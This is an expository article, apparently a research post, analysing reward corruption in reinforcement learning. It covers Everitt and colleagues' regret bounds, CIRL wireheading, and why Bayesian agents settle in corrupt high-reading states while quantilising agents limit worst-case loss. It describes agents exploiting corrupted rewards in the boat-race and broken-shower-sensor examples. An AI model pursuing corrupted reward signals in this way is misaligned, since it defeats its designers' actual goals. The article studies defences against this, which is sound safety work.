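$$\frac{b(\mu' \mid h)}{b(\mu \mid h)} = \frac{b(\mu')}{b(\mu)} \cdot \frac{P(h \mid \mu')}{P(h \mid \mu)} = \frac{b(\mu')}{b(\mu)} ,$$

because $h$ is equally probable in both. The agent can eliminate every environment that predicts different readings. Among those that remain, the odds stay where the prior put them, even after a million visits.

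Agents that learn from human behaviour can also fail this way. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), an agent works alongside a human supervisor and infers the reward function from what the supervisor does. Some people expected such agents to avoid the problem, because they use observations only as evidence and so should have no reason to prefer corrupt ones. *CIRL Wireheading*, a blog post about an example developed for the 2017 paper, gives a counterexample with two states. The supervisor prefers the first state. In the second, the supervisor tries to leave, but the agent misperceives this as a choice to stay. In the first, both of the supervisor's actions have the same effect, so they don't show which state the supervisor prefers. The agent trusts its observations unless it has evidence against them, and it has none, so it concludes that the supervisor prefers the second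 state and stays there.

A similar problem arises when rewards are missing instead of false. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (Kazemipour, Parisi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that see either the true reward or nothing. If even one reward is never observable, no algorithm can guarantee convergence to an optimal policy. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem unsolvable if no policy is optimal for all the reward functions that the agent cannot tell apart, and the ten-state example also fits that description.

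When an agent can never observe some rewards, Kazemipour and colleagues use a sensible fallback. They assume those rewards are as low as possible and find the best policy on that assumption. In their illustration, one direction leads to a snake, another to gold bars, and a third to something the agent never sees. The agent takes the gold, even though the unseen thing might be a treasure chest worth more. This works because the agent knows *which* reward is missing. In the ten-state example, though, any state could have a true reward of 0.1, so a pessimistic agent would have to assume 0.1 for all of them and would have no basis for choosing.

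### Which priors escape

The condition on the prior is that, for at least one environment in the class, some state has strictly higher expected true reward than all the others once the agent has visited every state. Without a strict preference, the true-reward agent could break ties in any way, including at random, which might lower its regret. Everitt and colleagues point out that almost every prior meets the condition. For any non-trivial class, the priors that meet it have measure 1 in the space of all priors, and the exceptions are some highly uniform priors. The RL agent needs no condition because only one state in the construction can have an observed reward of 1.

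A more cautious prior may change the agent's choice without improving the guarantee. Suppose the agent considers only the two explanations in the table and gives probability $x$ to the one with corruption. State 10 then has an expected true reward of $1 - 0.9x$, and state 9 has 0.9 either way, so the agent settles in state 10 if $x$ is below 1/9. If $x$ is 0.2, it settles in state 9, where its regret is 0.1 under both explanations. But the class also contains an environment in which states 1 and 9 are corrupt, and there this agent's regret is 0.9.

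### Good on average, bad in the worst case

The true-reward agent still maximises expected true reward under its prior. It also minimises expected regret under that prior, because the benchmark in the definition of regret doesn't depend on what the agent does. Everitt and colleagues use this fact in a later proof. If $x = 0.01$, the agent that settles in state 10 has an expected time-averaged regret of $0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.009$, but its worst-case regret is 0.9.

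Which number a designer should care about depends on where the 1% comes from. If it comes from testing many similar sensors, the average of 0.009 is a reasonable estimate of the loss. If it is a guess, no reading will ever correct it, whereas in ordinary Bayesian learning the data eventually outweigh the prior. The average then deserves much less weight, unless outside evidence supports the guess.

 

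Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, set out how the two measures are related. For a finite class of environments and a fixed horizon,

$$\min_{\pi} \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{M}} \mathrm{Reg}(\mu, \pi, s_0, t) = \max_{b} \min_{\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\mu \sim b}\left[\mathrm{Reg}(\mu, \pi, s_0, t)\right] ,$$

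provided that agents may randomise. On the left is the lowest worst-case regret that any agent can achieve. On the right, an adversary first picks the prior that makes the problem hardest, and the agent then does as well as it can on average, knowing that prior. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) has the same result for bandits whose rewards change over time, and uses the standard name for such a prior, "least favorable".

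A designer who wants a worst-case guarantee may need to do more than give the true-reward agent the least favourable prior. *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues, 2023) explains that for every prior there is an optimal policy that never randomises, but this policy is only a best response to that prior and need not have the lowest worst-case regret.

In the earlier case, either the kitchen or the shower has a true reward of 1 and the other has 0, and the readings are the same either way. Under the least favourable prior, which is 50:50, settling in the kitchen, settling in the shower and tossing a coin to choose between them all have an expected time-averaged regret of 0.5, but only the coin toss keeps regret to 0.5 in the worst case. The theorem's condition excludes ties like this one, and the guarantee depends on how the agent breaks the tie.

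The ten-state proof likewise uses only one fact about the agent, that it settles in a particular state when it sees particular readings. The proof applies whether the agent got there by maximising observed reward, by careful Bayesian reasoning or by always picking state 7. The University of Washington's *Lecture 5* makes the same point about bandits in which an adversary sets the losses, showing that for any deterministic algorithm the player uses, the adversary can design a game that defeats it.

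Everitt and colleagues use an analogy to Quicksort to explain why the worst case matters even though a broken sensor is not an adversary that anticipates the agent's actions. Quicksort sorts a list of $n$ items in on the order of $n \log n$ steps on average, but $n^2$ in the worst case. If the lists arrive in random order, the worst case hardly matters. If they might not, it is safer to shuffle each list first. Similarly, an agent would gain nothing by randomising if corruption affected states at random. But in the boat race and the shower, the corrupt states were exactly the ones the agent preferred, which would be a remarkable coincidence if corruption were random.

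Bad cases can also be common without anyone arranging them. Li and Vitanyi (1992), in *Average case complexity under the universal distribution equals worst-case complexity*, proved that any algorithm's average running time is of the same order as its worst case if inputs follow the universal distribution, which gives higher probability to inputs with short descriptions. For example, an already sorted list has a very short description and is one of the worst inputs for a simple version of Quicksort that always splits the list around its first item.

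In the ten-state example, even choosing a state at random helps. An agent that ignores the readings, picks one of the ten states with equal probability and stays there has an expected true reward of at least 0.55 per step. Its time-averaged regret is therefore at most 0.45, half that of the two Bayesian agents, though its total regret still grows linearly. *Minimax Regret for Partial Monitoring*, a 2022 paper on games with limited feedback, calls a game "hopeless" if even the best learner's worst-case regret grows linearly. No agent can avoid linear growth here, because the two explanations in the table have different best states and identical readings. Agents can still differ a lot in how much reward they lose per step. The uniform choice also ignores useful information, since at least eight of the ten readings are correct.

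## The bound for an agent that picks at random among high-reward states

Between trusting the highest reading and ignoring every reading there is a compromise, which Everitt and colleagues adapt from work by Jessica Taylor. Their quantilising agent uses the readings to rule out poor states, then chooses at random among the rest. It works as follows:

1. Walk at random until every state has had at least one visit.
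2. List the states with an observed reward of at least $\delta$.
3. Draw one state from the list, giving each the same probability.
4. Go to that state and stay there.

The designers set a threshold $\delta$ below 1 in advance, and the list is $S^\delta = \{s : \hat R(s) \ge \delta\}$. With $\delta = 0$, every state is on the list and the agent ignores the readings. With $\delta$ just below 1, only the states with the top readings are on it and the agent behaves much like the RL agent.

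If up to two of ten states may be corrupt, the formula derived below gives a threshold of about 0.55. If states 1 to 10 have observed rewards of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, the agent then picks at random among states 6 to 10. If no state is corrupt, its expected true reward is 0.8 per step and its regret is 0.2. If states 1 and 10 are corrupt and have swapped rewards, state 10 has a true reward of 0.1, so the expected true reward falls to 0.62 and the regret rises to 0.38. This is the highest regret the quantilising agent can have with these observed rewards under the assumptions, whereas the Bayesian agents could have a regret of 0.9.

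### Deriving the bound

The general result (Theorem 23 in the paper) requires the limit $q$ on the number of corrupt states and the easy-environment assumption. Suppose for now that all $n$ states are risky, and let $\rho = q/n$ be the limit on the share that are corrupt.

At most $q$ of the listed states are corrupt, so the agent draws an uncorrupted one with probability at least $1 - q/|S^\delta|$. In such a state the true reward equals the reading, which is at least $\delta$. In a corrupt state the true reward could be 0. Once the agent has settled, its expected true reward per step is therefore at least $\delta(1 - q/|S^\delta|)$. No policy can collect more than 1 per step, and the exploration phase has a finite expected length, so it drops out of the long-run average. In the limit, this gives

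$$\text{time-averaged regret} \;\le\; 1 - \delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{|S^\delta|}\right) .$$

A longer list dilutes the corrupt states, so the next step is to find out how short the list can be. Under the easy-environment assumption, at most a share $\delta$ of the states has true reward below $\delta$, which leaves at least $(1-\delta)n$ states that reach it. The paper's proof takes this as the minimum length of the list. That step has a gap, which can be repaired without changing the result. Substituting $(1-\delta)n$ for $|S^\delta|$ gives the bound

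$$1 - \delta\left(1 - \frac{\rho}{1-\delta}\right) .$$

The best threshold is easier to find after writing $x = 1 - \delta$ and multiplying out, which turns the bound into

$$x + \frac{\rho}{x} - \rho .$$

The first term is the reward the agent may give up by accepting states worth only $1 - x$. The second is the chance of drawing a corrupt state from a list that contains a share $x$ of all states. Lowering the threshold increases the first and reduces the second. The derivative, $1 - \rho/x^2$, is zero when $x = \sqrt\rho$, where the two terms are equal. The best threshold is therefore $\delta = 1 - \sqrt\rho$, and the bound becomes

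$$2\sqrt\rho - \rho \;=\; 1 - \left(1 - \sqrt\rho\right)^2 .$$

| Corrupt share $\rho$ | Best threshold $\delta$ | Bound on time-averaged regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.968 | 0.062 |
| 1% | 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 4% | 0.8 | 0.36 |
| 25% | 0.5 | 0.75 |

With a thousand risky states and two corrupt ones, both Bayesian agents had a worst-case regret of 0.999, while the bound for the quantilising agent is 0.087. Because this bound scales roughly with the square root of the corrupt share, halving it requires cutting that share to about a quarter of its current value.

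The bounds in the lower rows of the table are weaker than they look. Under the same assumption about true rewards, the agent that ignores its readings always has a regret below 0.5. The theorem's bound is above 0.5 once $\rho$ exceeds about 8.6%, so the 0.75 in the last row is not a useful guarantee.

Part of the reason is that the proof values every uncorrupted state on the list at exactly $\delta$, when most are worth more. Suppose a hundred states have true rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, which are the lowest the assumption permits, and one of the states is corrupt. With $\delta = 0.9$, eleven states belong on the list. Regret is highest when the corrupt state is the one worth 0.01 and its observed reward is 0.9 or more, which brings the list to twelve. The true rewards on the list then average 0.87, so the worst-case regret is 0.13, compared with a bound of 0.19.

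The designers need a value of $\rho$ to set the threshold, and they may get it wrong. Suppose the corrupt share is 1%. If they believe it is 0.1% and set $\delta$ to 0.968, the formula $x + \rho/x - \rho$ gives a bound of 0.34. If they believe it is 10% and set $\delta$ to 0.684, the bound is also 0.34. In the hundred-state example, the actual worst cases are 0.21 and 0.18, respectively. A tenfold error in either direction substantially weakens the guarantee, but it remains far better than any guarantee the Bayesian agents have.

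### Repairing the proof

The gap is in the minimum length of the list. The easy-environment assumption restricts *true* rewards, but the agent builds its list from *observed* rewards. It leaves out a corrupt state with a true reward of 1 and an observed reward of 0.1, so the list can be shorter than $(1-\delta)n$.

This can happen in the ten-state example with $\delta = 0.8$. Three states have true rewards of 0.8, 0.9 and 1. If the last two are corrupt and have an observed reward of 0.1, the list contains one state, although $(1-\delta)n$ is 2. Putting $|S^\delta| = 1$ and $q = 2$ into the first inequality gives a bound of 1.8, which guarantees nothing. But the agent settles in the one listed state, which has a true reward of 0.8, so its regret is 0.2. The theorem still holds because a corrupt state with a high true reward and a low observed reward can't also be a bad state that the agent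 mistakes for a good one.

To make this precise, call a state good if its true reward is at least $\delta$, and let $N$ be the number of good states. Suppose $h$ of them are corrupt and have readings below $\delta$, so they are missing from the list. Suppose also that $d$ states are decoys, with true rewards below $\delta$ but readings at or above it. All of these states are corrupt, so $h + d \le q$. The list contains $N - h$ good states and $d$ decoys, and the agent draws a good one with probability

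$$\frac{N-h}{N-h+d} .$$

If $N$ is larger than $q$, this is smallest when every corrupt state is a decoy, because hiding a good state uses up a fault that would do more harm as a decoy. So the probability is at least

$$\frac{N}{N+q} \;\ge\; 1 - \frac{q}{N} .$$

The inequality holds because $(N+q)(N-q) = N^2 - q^2 \le N^2$. The regret is therefore at most $1 - \delta(1 - q/N)$, which is the first inequality with $N$ in place of the length of the list. The assumption guarantees that $N$ is at least $(1-\delta)n$, so the rest of the derivation is valid. At the recommended threshold, $N$ is at least $\sqrt{qn}$, which is larger than $q$ unless every state may be corrupt.

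The repaired argument also gives a slightly tighter bound. If we keep $N/(N+q)$ instead of the simpler expression, the bound at the same threshold is $2\sqrt\rho/(1+\sqrt\rho)$. This is 0.18 instead of 0.19 for a corrupt share of 1%, and 0.67 instead of 0.75 for 25%.

For their negative theorem, Everitt and colleagues construct a class of environments in which the observed rewards must meet the same condition as the true ones. The original step is valid for that class, but Theorem 23 covers any class that meets the assumptions, so it needs the repair.

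A second correction is that $n$ should count only the risky states. The paper divides $q$ by the number of all states, which is right if none are safe. But the easy-environment assumption covers only risky states, and the safe ones may all have low rewards. Suppose the hundred states from before are risky and there are also 900 safe states with a reward of 0.1. Dividing by all 1,000 states gives a corrupt share of 0.1%, a threshold of 0.968 and a regret bound of 0.062. Only four risky states reach that threshold, and with one decoy the list has five. The regret is then 0.21, more than three times the bound. Dividing by the hundred risky states gives a corrupt share of 1%, and the bound of 0.19 at a threshold of 0.9 is correct. Safe states with true rewards above the threshold don't invalidate the bound, since they only add good states to the list.

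### Exploration and noisy readings

The theorem bounds a limit, so it does not bound how long the agent takes to get there. A random walk can be extremely slow. For example, an agent might face a row of ten states beyond the starting point, with five actions in each state. One action moves the agent forward, one keeps it where it is, and the other three send it back to the start. An agent that knows the way reaches the last state in ten steps, whereas a random walk takes about 1.75 million on average. Any method that eventually visits every state would support the same bound, so the random walk is easy to improve on. Everitt and colleagues call the agent extremely inefficient in data, memory and computation, and list an efficient version as an open problem.

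They also extend the result to noisy rewards. The agent revisits each state until it can estimate the average reading to within $\varepsilon$, with confidence $1 - \varepsilon$. They set $\varepsilon = 1/t$ for a run of $t$ steps and state the same bound as before. This choice is too strict for ordinary noise, because the error of an average shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of visits. Estimating a state's average to within $1/t$ takes on the order of $t^2$ visits, but the agent has only $t$ steps.

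A looser choice such as $\varepsilon = t^{-1/4}$ works. It requires roughly $\sqrt t$ visits per state, up to a logarithmic factor, which is a vanishing share of the run. For a million steps, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.03, and a standard confidence interval requires about 2,000 visits to each state. The agent should also lower its threshold by $\varepsilon$ so that a small estimation error doesn't exclude a good state. As $t$ grows, the effects of exploration and estimation error on the average regret shrink to zero, leaving the original bound.

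### What the random draw protects against

As in the Quicksort analogy, the random draw helps only against badly placed corruption. But the quantilising agent differs from the RL agent both in choosing at random and in accepting readings below the maximum. The hundred-state example separates the effects of these two differences. If one sensor, equally likely to be any of the hundred, is stuck at 1, an agent that goes to the highest reading and breaks ties with a coin toss has an expected regret of about 0.25, because half of the time it picks the state with the stuck sensor. The quantilising agent with $\delta = 0.9$ has an expected regret of about 0.09. An agent that always goes to the third-highest reading, without any randomness, does better than either, with an expected regret of about 0.01.

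That agent relies on knowing how sensors fail. If the sensor in the state worth 0.01 reads 0.985 instead of 1, its reading is the third-highest, and the agent settles there with a regret of 0.99. For any fixed rule, some fault causes a similar failure. The quantilising agent's regret is at most 0.13 wherever the fault is and whatever the faulty sensor reads. Designers with good statistics on their sensors can do better than quantilising, which is meant for cases where they know roughly how many sensors may be wrong but not which ones, or how.

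The protection also depends on the problem being fixed before the random choice is made. Quicksort repeatedly splits a list around one item, called the pivot, which some versions pick at random. *A Killer Adversary for Quicksort* (McIlroy, 1999) shows how to make even those versions slow. A standard sorting routine gets information about the items only by calling an outside function that compares two of them. McIlroy's comparison function leaves the items' values undecided for as long as possible, then fixes them so that each pivot is smaller than almost all the other items. Each split then removes only a few items. Picking the pivot at random doesn't help, because the function sets the values after the pivot is picked. Against one commercial version of Quicksort, the function forced about $n^2/4$ comparisons, or 250,000 for a list of a thousand items.

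A quantilising agent would be vulnerable to corruption that appears after the draw. If whichever state the agent picked then became corrupt and lost its true reward, the regret could be close to 1, however many high-reward states it had to choose from. The theorem excludes this case because the corruption function doesn't change over time. In practice, though, a robot that stays in one place for months might wear out the sensor there, and having chosen the place at random would not help.

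Everitt and colleagues also offer a justification based on Goodhart's law, which holds that most measures of success stop being good measures once they become targets. Taken literally, the law would rule out reinforcement learning. On a softer reading, observed reward remains a useful guide as long as the agent doesn't pursue it too hard, and $\delta$ controls how hard the agent pursues it. This fits the mathematics reasonably well, because as the threshold rises, there are fewer good states but the limit on decoys stays at $q$, so a high observed reward becomes weaker evidence of a high true reward.

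### Why random actions are not enough

Many ordinary learning algorithms act at random to some extent. An $\varepsilon$-greedy agent usually takes the action that looks best, but with a small probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one of all its actions at random. A softmax agent picks each action with a probability that rises exponentially with the action's estimated value. Neither has a guarantee like the quantilising agent's. Everitt and colleagues show this with a counterexample that adds more actions to the kitchen and shower example (Example 24 in the full paper, 23 in the conference version).

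The kitchen's true and observed rewards are both 0.9. The shower has an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. In either place, the first of $k$ actions leads to the kitchen and the other $k - 1$ lead to the shower. Because the observed reward is higher in the shower, both algorithms learn to value each of those $k - 1$ actions above the first.

The $\varepsilon$-greedy agent goes to the kitchen only when it acts at random and picks the first action, which happens with probability $\varepsilon/k$. With ten actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it spends 1% of its time in the kitchen and has a time-averaged regret of 0.89. More randomness doesn't help much. The softmax agent never gives the first action a higher probability than any other, so it spends at most $1/k$ of its time in the kitchen whatever its settings. With ten actions, its regret is at least 0.81. As $k$ grows, the regret of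 both agents approaches 0.9.

The quantilising agent picks at random from two states, so the number of actions that lead to each doesn't matter. It settles in the kitchen with probability 1/2, and its regret is 0.45. This requires a threshold of 0.9 or less. With a higher threshold, the agent can pick only the shower and does as badly as the RL agent. Theorem 23 doesn't cover this example because half of the states have a true reward of 0, but the two agents' regrets can be calculated directly and compared.

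Drawing from states avoids the problem of duplicate actions, but duplicate states can cause a similar one. If the designers describe the shower as 99 separate positions, each with the same faulty reading, the list contains 99 corrupt states and one kitchen state. The theorem still holds, because $q$ has to count all 99, but it no longer gives a useful guarantee. The corrupt share therefore depends on how the designers describe the environment as well as on how many things can go wrong in it. In the boat race, where the state has to include the boat's progress and the time elapsed, one loop in the lagoon becomes many corrupt states.

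### A constant loss, decided by one draw

The bound doesn't shrink as the agent runs for longer. With a corrupt share of 1%, it allows a loss of 190,000 units of true reward in every million steps after exploration, so it allows regret to grow linearly. Everitt and colleagues prove a sublinear bound in the same paper, but it is for the true-reward agent when it can also get information about a state's reward from other states.

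The loss is real, not just a weakness of the proof. In the hundred-state example, the agent loses an expected 0.13 per step for as long as it runs. Even if nothing is corrupt, it loses 0.05 per step on average, because it picks at random from the top eleven states instead of choosing the best one. This loss is the trade-off for reducing the worst case from 0.99 to 0.13. In their conference version, Everitt and colleagues call this kind of trade-off "sometimes reasonable", but warn that the loss may be much larger if many states can be corrupt or few have high rewards.

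The expected regret of 0.13 is also an average over possible draws, whereas each agent draws one state and stays there. In the worst case, it has an 11 in 12 chance of drawing a state with true reward of at least 0.9, and a 1 in 12 chance of drawing one with true reward of 0.01. The standard deviation of its true reward per step is 0.26. The agent can't tell from later observations which kind of state it drew, because the observed reward in the corrupt state is as high as in the others.

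The agent could reduce this spread by drawing a new state every 10,000 steps, which gives a hundred draws in a million steps. Its expected reward stays the same, apart from the time spent travelling, and the standard deviation of its average reward falls to about 0.026. But it is almost certain to spend at least one long period in the corrupt state, and it will spend about a twelfth of the run there. Drawing again is the better design for a cleaning robot that only wastes its time in the corrupt state. If a single long stay there could do permanent damage, it is better to draw once and accept the one-in-twelve risk, although the two designs have almost the same expected regret.

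## How the share of high-reward states sets the strength of the bound

The easy-environment assumption fixes how common high-reward states must be, but real environments may have far fewer or far more. Everitt and colleagues point out that they could have formalised the assumption in many other ways. Their proof uses this requirement only to set a minimum number of high-reward states, so any other minimum can take its place.

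Let the reward profile $g(\delta)$ be the share of risky states that are certain to have a true reward of at least $\delta$. With $n$ risky states, at least $g(\delta)\,n$ of them are then good, and the argument behind Theorem 23 gives

$$\text{time-averaged regret} \;\le\; \min_{\delta}\left[\,1 - \delta\left(1 - \frac{\rho}{g(\delta)}\right)\right] .$$

The original assumption corresponds to $g(\delta) = 1 - \delta$. The bound depends on the corrupt share $\rho$ only through $\rho/g(\delta)$, the ratio of corrupt states to high-reward ones. The agent must still be able to reach every state and stay there.

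### Three reward profiles

Suppose that at most 0.1% of the states are corrupt, such as one in a thousand. A convenient family of profiles is $g(\delta) = (1-\delta)^\beta$, where a larger $\beta$ makes good states rarer. With $x = 1 - \delta$, the expression to minimise is

$$x + \frac{\rho}{x^{\beta}} - \frac{\rho}{x^{\beta-1}} .$$

The table gives the results for three values of $\beta$. The last column is the regret of an agent that ignores its readings and picks a state at random, when the true rewards are as low as the profile allows.

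| $\beta$ | Share of states worth 0.9 or more | Best threshold $\delta$ | Good states per thousand at that threshold | Bound on regret | Regret if the agent ignores readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 0.968 | 32 | 0.062 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1% | 0.877 | 16 | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.775 | 12 | 0.29 | 0.75 |

As good states become rarer, the agent has to lower its threshold so that enough of them qualify. At $\beta = 3$, the threshold is 0.775 and the agent's regret is at most 0.29.

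When $\rho$ is small, the last term of the expression matters little. Without it, the minimum is at $x = (\beta\rho)^{1/(\beta+1)}$ and equals

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta}\right)(\beta\rho)^{1/(\beta+1)} ,$$

so the bound scales roughly as $\rho^{1/(\beta+1)}$. To halve it, designers have to cut the corrupt share to about an eighth of its value if $\beta = 2$ and a sixteenth if $\beta = 3$, instead of a quarter. Fixing sensors therefore pays off more slowly where very good states are rare.

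Rewards can also be all or nothing, with a share $p$ of the states having a true reward of 1 and the rest 0. Then $g(\delta) = p$ for every positive threshold, and with the threshold set just below 1 the bound is $\rho/p$. If 0.1% of states are corrupt, the bound is 2% when 5% of states have a reward of 1, and 50% when only 0.2% do.

If $p$ is no larger than $\rho$, the formula gives no guarantee, and no other method can give one. Every good state might be corrupt and have an observed reward of 0, like all the other states. Whatever the agent does, it spends at most a share $p$ of its time in some set of $pn$ states. Those could be the good ones, so its worst-case regret is at least $1 - p$. The easy-environment assumption was meant to exclude this needle-in-a-haystack problem, but it also excludes many environments where some guarantee is possible, since it is enough for the good states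 to outnumber the corrupt ones.

The figure of 50% is also too pessimistic. With two good states and one corrupt one among a thousand, the worst case for the quantilising agent is that three states have an observed reward of 1 and one of them has a true reward of 0, which gives a regret of 1/3. In general, the worst case is $\rho/(p+\rho)$ as long as $p$ is larger than $\rho$, and no agent can improve on it. If $pn + q$ states have an observed reward of 1, an agent cannot tell the $q$ corrupt ones from the rest. The corrupt states may be the $q$ states it visits most, and it spends at least a fraction $q/(pn+q)$ of its time in the group on those.

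Good states have to outnumber corrupt ones, but they can be rare. In an environment with a million states, a thousand good ones and ten corrupt ones, the regret is at most 1%, although an agent choosing at random would find a good state only once in a thousand tries. If half of all states are good but 40% are corrupt, the worst-case regret is 44%, only slightly better than the 50% from random choice.

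### Choosing a threshold without knowing the profile

The best threshold depends on the profile, and designers may misjudge the profile. Suppose they assume $\beta = 1$ and set $\delta$ to 0.968, but the true value is $\beta = 2$. Then only one state in a thousand is certain to reach the threshold. If one state is corrupt, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing. The opposite mistake does much less harm. If they assume $\beta = 2$ and set $\delta$ to 0.877 when the true value is $\beta = 1$, the bound is 0.13 instead of 0.062. Designers who are unsure of $\beta$ are therefore safer assuming that good states are rarer than they probably are.

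The agent can avoid most of this problem by setting the threshold itself. After it has visited every state, it can count how many readings reach each possible threshold. As in the derivation of Theorem 23, a random draw from a list of $L$ states has an expected true reward of at least

$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{q}{L}\right) .$$

This holds for any list that the readings produce, with no assumption about true rewards. The agent can calculate it for every $\delta$ and use the threshold that gives the highest value.

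The agent loses very little by counting when good states clearly outnumber corrupt ones. At most $q$ good states can be missing from the list, so $L$ is at least $g(\delta)\,n - q$. For $\beta = 1$ and a corrupt share of 0.1%, counting raises the bound only from 0.062 to 0.063. Everitt and colleagues leave open when their more general agent could adapt $\delta$ as it interacts with the environment. In the simple setting, where the agent can stay in any state, counting is enough. The agent still needs to know $q$, which it can't learn by counting.

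### No agent can beat the square root

Under the original assumption, the bound shrinks like $\sqrt\rho$. No agent can improve this to regret proportional to $\rho$, and a version of the swap that defeated the Bayesian agents shows why.

Suppose there are $n$ risky states with observed rewards $1/n, 2/n, \ldots, 1$, and the agent can move from any state to any other in one step. The $\sqrt{qn}$ states with the highest observed rewards form the top group, which is a share $\sqrt\rho$ of all states. $M$ is the long-run share of time the agent spends in this group.

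If nothing is corrupt, every state outside the top group is worth at most $1 - \sqrt\rho$, while the best state is worth 1. The agent's regret is at least

$$(1 - M)\sqrt\rho .$$

Now take the $q/2$ states of the top group that the agent visits most, and swap their true rewards with those of the $q/2$ lowest states, leaving all readings as they were. This makes $q$ states corrupt, which is allowed. As in the ten-state example, the assumption still holds and the agent behaves as before. The swapped states are the most visited $q/2$ out of $\sqrt{qn}$, so they take up at least a share

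$$M \cdot \frac{q/2}{\sqrt{qn}} = \frac{M\sqrt\rho}{2}$$

of its time. They are now worth almost nothing, and some other state is worth 1, so the regret is at least about $M\sqrt\rho/2$.

An agent that avoids the top group does badly in the first environment, and one that favours it does badly in the second. The two lower limits are equal at $M = 2/3$, so every agent has a worst-case regret of at least about $\sqrt\rho/3$. For a corrupt share of 0.1%, this is 0.011, compared with an upper bound of 0.062 for the quantilising agent.

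Most of that sixfold gap comes from slack in the two arguments, and it closes if both are tightened. For the lower limit, change the readings so that the $q$ states with the lowest readings read 1 instead. Any $q$ states could now be worth almost nothing without violating the assumption. Let $W$ be the share of time that the agent spends in its $q$ most visited states. If these are the decoys, it loses about $W$. No other state gets more than $W/q$ of its time, so it has to spread itself over at least about $q/W$ states. Even if it picks the highest readings, they fall short of 1 by about $\rho/(2W)$ on average. Its total loss is therefore at least about

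$$W + \frac{\rho}{2W} \;\ge\; \sqrt{2\rho} .$$

The upper bound improves if the proof stops valuing every good state at exactly $\delta$. Again let $x = 1 - \delta$. If each of the $N$ good states fell short of 1 by the full $x$, their shortfalls would add up to $Nx$. But the assumption requires at least $yn$ states to fall short by no more than $y$, for every $y$ up to $x$, and this reduces the total by at least

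$$\int_0^x yn \, dy = \frac{nx^2}{2} .$$

The decoys add at most $q$. With $x = \sqrt{2\rho}$, the reduction equals $q$, so it offsets the decoys, and the average shortfall on the list is at most $x$. The result also holds if some corrupt states are good states with low observed reward, since losing a good state from the list does less harm than adding a decoy.

A quantilising agent with a threshold of $1 - \sqrt{2\rho}$ has a regret of at most $\sqrt{2\rho}$, which is about 0.045 when the corrupt share $\rho$ is 0.1%. When $\rho$ is small and there are many states, no agent can guarantee noticeably less. The 2017 bound of roughly $2\sqrt\rho$ is about 40% too high, but its threshold of $\delta = 1 - \sqrt\rho$ is nearly right, since it gives a worst-case regret of about $1.5\sqrt\rho$, or 0.047 for the same corrupt share.

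For other values of $\beta$, the states the agent must fall back on are worse by an amount of order $(\rho/W)^{1/\beta}$. Balancing this against $W$ gives $\rho^{1/(\beta+1)}$, so this rate can't be improved either, except by constant factors.

### The same trade-off with infinitely many options

The exponent $1/(\beta+1)$ also appears in a bandit problem without corruption, in which a learner plays $n$ rounds with infinitely many options, called arms. The learner can't try them all, so it needs an assumption about how likely a new arm is to be good. Wang, Audibert and Munos, in *Algorithms for Infinitely Many-Armed Bandits* (2008), assume that a new arm comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible average reward with a probability of order $\varepsilon^\beta$. If the best possible average is 1, this is the profile $(1-\delta)^\beta$ with $\varepsilon = 1 - \delta$. *Bandits on graphs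 and structures* (2026) calls $\beta$ the key parameter because the learner has to try fewer arms when $\beta$ is smaller.

To find an arm within $\varepsilon$ of the best, the learner has to try on the order of $\varepsilon^{-\beta}$ arms, and most of them are poor. After that it loses up to $\varepsilon$ per round. Ignoring constants, its average loss is

$$\varepsilon + \frac{1}{n}\,\varepsilon^{-\beta} .$$

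This is the same expression as the quantilising agent's $x + \rho\,x^{-\beta}$, with $1/n$ in place of $\rho$. If the reward threshold is too high, the learner spends too many rounds searching, and decoys make up too much of the quantilising agent's short list. Both do best with an intermediate threshold, which gives the learner an average loss of order $n^{-1/(\beta+1)}$.

Wang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can beat this rate. Their algorithm reaches it, up to logarithmic factors, if the best average is 1 or $\beta$ is at least 1. In the remaining case, where there are many near-optimal arms with noisy rewards, its average loss falls only as $1/\sqrt n$, and they don't know whether that can be improved. The quantilising agent's bound has no such exception, because its readings are free of noise.

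For $\beta = 1$, even the constants are similar. Wang and colleagues describe earlier work on arms that pay 0 or 1, with average rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1. One strategy plays an arm until it first pays 0, then moves on to a new one. Its total regret is at most $2\sqrt n$, and no strategy can get below $\sqrt{2n}$. Over a thousand rounds, the upper bound is 0.063 per round and the lower bound is 0.045. With one corrupt state in a thousand, the lower limit for any agent is also about 0.045, and the 2017 bound is 0.062.

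The all-or-nothing profile also has a counterpart in bandit problems. *Bandits with many optimal arms* (2021) describes a learner that draws arms from a pool in which a fixed proportion is optimal. In *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, Ji, Di and colleagues (2026) consider $K$ arms, of which $A$ are equally good and the rest are worse. Their algorithm runs a standard bandit method on a small random subset that almost certainly contains a good arm. If $A$ is small compared with $K$, the regret after $T$ rounds is about $\sqrt{KT/A}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. With $p = A/K$, that is $1/\sqrt{pT}$ per round. If 5% of the arms are good, per-round regret is roughly 0.004 after a million rounds and keeps falling, because repeated draws of a bad arm eventually reveal that it is bad. For the agent with corrupt rewards, $\rho/p$ stays at 2% however long it runs, since a decoy gives the same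 high reading on every visit.

Suk and Kim (2025), in *Tracking Most Significant Shifts in Infinite-Armed Bandits*, let an adversary change an arm's average reward after the learner has started to use it. Their algorithm adds up how far the observed rewards fall short of 1. Once the sum is too large for a problem in which nothing has changed, the algorithm restarts with new arms. If a sensor were stuck at 1, the sum would stay at zero and the algorithm would never restart.

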